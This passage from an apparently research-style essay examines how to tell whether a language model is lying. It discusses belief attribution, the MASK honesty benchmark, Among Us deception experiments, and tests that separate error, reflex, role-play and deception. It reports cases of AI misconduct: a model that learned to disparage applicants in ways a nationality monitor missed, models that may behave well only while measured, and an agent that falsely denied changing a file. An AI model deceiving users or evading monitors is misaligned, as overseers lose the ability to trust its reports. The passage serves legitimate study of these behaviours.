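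Another solution is to ask the surveyor about a hypothetical roof for which she knows the odds. Suppose she knows the probability that someone damaged it, and knows that it is sound otherwise. With equal stakes, she would call it sound until the probability of damage passed 0.5. With stakes of 4 and 0.25, she would do so until it passed 16/17, or about 0.94. The point at which she changes her answer reveals her stakes, and we can then infer her credence from her ordinary choices.

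However, these choices are about an imagined roof. Baccelli argues that every complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices. This is a difficulty with language models, because putting a model in an imagined situation means prompting it, and the model may respond to the prompt as if it were fact, fiction or an instruction.

### What an agent's adaptability reveals

An observer can learn more from an agent's behaviour if they can change the agent's environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policies.

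For example, suppose a forecaster scores 1 for saying correctly whether a roof leaks and 0 otherwise, and its credence that the roof leaks is 0.2. We then tell it that, with probability q, someone has made a hole in the roof. Its credence in a leak becomes q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 0.5 when q is 0.375. An observer who sees the forecaster change its answer at q = 0.375 can work out that its original credence was 0.2. In their proof, Richens and Everitt likewise mix interventions in different proportions and find the mixtures at which the best policy changes.

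The theorem has several conditions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines its utility. Sorting patients by risk qualifies, but treating them does not.
- The best policy depends on how the environment works.
- The agent knows what has changed, and does well after every "local" intervention (one that alters a variable without reference to the others) and every random mixture of them.
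- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of the results and never their average.

If the agent's policies are not quite optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model. When the shortfall in utility is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

The theorem's conditions limit how much it helps with deception. The first is that the surveyor's stakes are known. The second excludes deceivers, because they act to change what someone else does, although Richens and Everitt expect that they can drop this condition. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that act over many steps in an environment they can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this to environments the agent sees only in part,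 which matters here because a deceiver can't observe the target's beliefs.

An observer who sees the agent in only one environment learns much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works on its usual patients. Treatment A succeeds 40 per cent of the time and treatment B 60 per cent. Now the AI has to treat patients whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen:

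| Causal model the AI may have | Success of A on the new patients | Success of B on the new patients | What the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

The data still imply that the AI expects B's success rate to be between 40 points lower and 80 points higher than A's, but that range is too wide to predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't infer from such behaviour alone whether an AI thinks its own decisions are harmful or fair.

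### Reflexes that look like plans

A single transcript of a language model saying something false therefore leaves a lot open. Smith and colleagues describe what it leaves open with a scale adapted from research on animals:

- *Passive deception* is a fixed feature of the deceiver, like a stick insect's body.
- *Conditioned deception* is a response to a cue, like the opossum's playing dead.
- *Tactical deception* is something the deceiver does because of the effect it will have on the target's state of mind.

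A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may have a view about what its owner believes, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. Likewise, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

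In a harder case, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which approved or rejected them. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could show which explanation is right.

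They think this distinction matters in practice because developers can measure and train away a habit such as flattery, but a model that deceives tactically might detect the measurement and behave well until it ends.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a story that encourages it. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach that nobody else knows about. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone, just as an actor who says false lines on stage isn't trying to fool the audience.

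Smith and colleagues looked for evidence that models recognise such prompts as artificial. They showed several Google models prompts from the test that includes the White House story, along with prompts from real applications, and asked the models which ones they were likely to meet in use. Larger and newer models generally rated most of the test prompts much less plausible. When asked what job the author of a test prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't show what a model assumes when nobody asks. Trading scenarios like Shkolnikov's also leave it unclear whether the model is role-playing.

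An instruction can also lead a model to give a false answer without trying to mislead. In one experiment, the user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses would help them build a weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A competent deceiver would have left out the explanation. Gemma seems to have looked for a compromise between refusing and following the format, though it may instead have wanted to deceive and been unable to keep from explaining itself.

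In other cases the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The effect disappeared if the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to be someone much less plausible. They conclude that the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the characters in the test prompts when told it could stop role-playing.

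Researchers usually try to find out what a model believes by asking it the same question several times in different words. This fails when the model is keeping up a lie, because it will lie in those answers too. Researchers then have to infer its belief from what it says in other contexts, but the Qwen case shows that a belief may not carry over from one context to another.

Biologists can usually guess an animal's desires (food, safety, a mate) and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are in doubt. If the model only converses, we can't compare what it says with what it does. When it says one thing in one place and the opposite in another, we have no more reason to take one statement as its belief than the other.

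### Attempts to get round the problem

Smith and colleagues assess five ways of avoiding these difficulties and think that none is enough alone.

The first approach is to look for statements the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive. This should catch every lie, and such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But a model can state a falsehood out of trained reflex, without its beliefs playing any part, and it is unclear whether a line in a story counts as a falsehood. Researchers also still have to know what the model believes at the time.

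Another approach is to read the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is usually beyond dispute. But a deception detector tested only on such cases might be responding to the written plan, and could miss a model that deceived without writing anything down. Later models may do more of their reasoning internally, or encode what they write.

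Researchers can also train a model to have a known false belief, for example by giving it many invented documents in which the belief is true. This works for some beliefs and fails for others, especially implausible ones, so researchers still have to check whether the model holds the belief, using the same methods as for any other model. Training a model to lie more often may only teach it to say false things reflexively. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model trained to think that the user is a woman, and to conceal this, may still give different advice as a result.

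Studying models as they perform tasks gives researchers real actions to compare with the models' statements, but it also increases the number of possible explanations. The last option is to build detectors on simple cases and hope they work on complex ones. They might, but confirming this requires some correctly labelled complex cases, which researchers don't have.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

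The White House prompt comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a large-scale attempt to measure lying. Ren and colleagues point out that many tests of honesty measure knowledge instead, since a model that knows more will say fewer false things. They therefore measure honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts.

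Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers pressure the model to misstate it, for instance by requesting a press release that needs a better figure. Separately, they ask about the claim three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no claim. If the answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that the model has no belief about the claim. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the extracted claims. On a sample of 150, this procedure agreed with human labels 86.4 per cent of the time.

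Among the ten models with listed lying rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6 per cent of cases, and Grok 2 most, in 63 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Later honesty scores are much higher. The best on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, are about 96 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning gets 95.3 per cent. Most of these scores were already on a September 2025 version of the page, Scale AI's *MASK*, so they mainly describe models that newer ones have replaced. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer models. Accuracy still rises with computing power, and most of the seven follow the earlier trend in honesty, but two are much more honest than it predicts.

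The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model does *not* lie, so it also counts evasive replies and cases where a belief is missing, which together make up 25 to 35 per cent of responses. A model with a score of 95 may therefore have said what it believed in only 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

Ren and colleagues anticipated some of the objections from role-play and changed beliefs, so they left out obviously fictional settings and any prompt that claims new evidence. But their definition of a lie includes an intention to be believed, and they don't test for that intention. Instead, they choose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. In 27 per cent of the leaderboard's examples, the relevant fact appears only in the prompt, and nobody asks the model whether it believes that fact. The White House breach is one of these examples. If Gemini took the story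 as fiction, it had no belief about the documents that its statement could contradict.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Ren and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure an overall tendency to lie. They object to relying on its labels for individual replies, as other researchers have done. Role-playing may also affect the overall trend. Larger models were better at spotting that the prompts were artificial, so some of the fall in honesty could come from larger models playing along more readily. Ren and colleagues report that models often admitted afterwards that they had lied, but a model that was only playing a role would also agree that its statement was false.

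### Language models playing Among Us

Games give models a reason to deceive without telling them to. In Among Us, a few impostors try to eliminate the other players, called the crew, who try to identify them in meetings and vote them out. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games between copies of Llama 3.2, with four to eight players each. A second model, Gemini, sorted what the players said in meetings into three forms of deception:

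| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal, but not false | 91.2% |
| Falsification | False, and the speaker knows it | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaves out a relevant fact | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | Missing or unreadable | 6.0% |

Gemini's labels matched human ones in 86 per cent of a sample of 50. Equivocation was more common in games where players voted out more of the group (a correlation of 0.57), but no form of deception predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehood, leaving vagueness as the low-risk alternative.

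These figures are weak evidence about intention. Equivocation was also by far the most common label for the crew, who have no murders to hide, so much of what Gemini labelled may have been ordinary vagueness. Games with more votes also have more meetings, and so more talk to label, which alone could produce some of the correlation. The impostors may well have been trying to mislead the crew, but to show this, researchers would need to change what the crew already knew, or what a false belief would lead the crew to do, and see whether the impostors spoke differently.

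### Looking wider or looking inside

Interpretationists and representationalists respond to this problem differently. An interpretationist who has too little behaviour to go on would look for more, including behaviour in situations that the experimenter invents. Some uncertainty will remain, but it is often harmless. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, and the difference doesn't matter. It would matter in the surveyor's case, because whether she lied depends on what she believed about the roof.

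Some early decision theorists took a similar view of probabilities. They saw no need to ask which of two sets of credences an agent really has if both predict the same choices. Tsakas replies that we often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their choices. For example, an investor asks a property expert about future prices to make her own decision. The buyer of the leaking house has a similar interest in what the surveyor thought.

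A representationalist can say that the two surveyors differ internally, even if their choices are alike, and look for the state that registers the roof's condition. Researchers can look for such a state in a language model with probes for truth, but they need correctly labelled examples to check a probe. The model may also have no such state. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies, some of which an observer would call strategic deception. No probe could detect a pattern common to its lies. A strict representationalist would conclude that the table has no beliefs and deceives nobody, while an interpretationist who goes only by behaviour might call it a deceiver.

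Both sides need the same experiments for any system less strange than that. Interpretationists use them to choose between interpretations, and representationalists use them to label the test cases for a probe.

### Experiments that separate error, reflex and deception

In October 2026, ABC News reported that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied an action, and that the company had no satisfying explanation. A false denial could be an error, a reflex, part of a role or an attempt to deceive. Suppose that another agent changes a configuration file and then tells the user that it didn't. Each explanation predicts something different if the experimenter reruns the case with one change:

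| Change | Honest error | Reflex | Role-play | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later task will fail unless the agent restores the file | Does not restore it | May restore it | May restore it | Restores it |
| The user has already read a log of every change | Still denies it | Still denies it | Does what the character would do | Denies it less often |
| Admitting the change would now serve the agent's goal | Still denies it | Still denies it | Does what the character would do | Admits it |
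| The user invites the agent to drop any role | Still denies it | Still denies it | Admits it | May still deny it |

Restoring the file shows that the agent kept track of what it had done, which rules out an honest error, but it doesn't show why the agent denied what it had done. To find out why, the experimenter has to change what the user knows or what the agent stands to gain, and Shkolnikov's trading experiment varied both. The dog could be tested in a similar way, by seeing whether it stops whining when its owner is sceptical.

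The payoff test is the hardest to run because it requires knowing the agent's goal. An experimenter who guesses wrong will see no change in behaviour and may mistake a deceiver for an agent with a reflex. Varying several possible payoffs would help. Stating the odds, as with the imagined roof, would also help to show how much the agent cares about each result.

All four tests also assume that the agent believes the altered case is real. If it recognises an experiment, it may restore the file and admit the change because it expects someone to check. A deceptive agent would then pass as honest. The experimenter should therefore find out how plausible each version of the case seems to the agent, preferably by asking a separate copy, since the question could make the tested copy suspicious.
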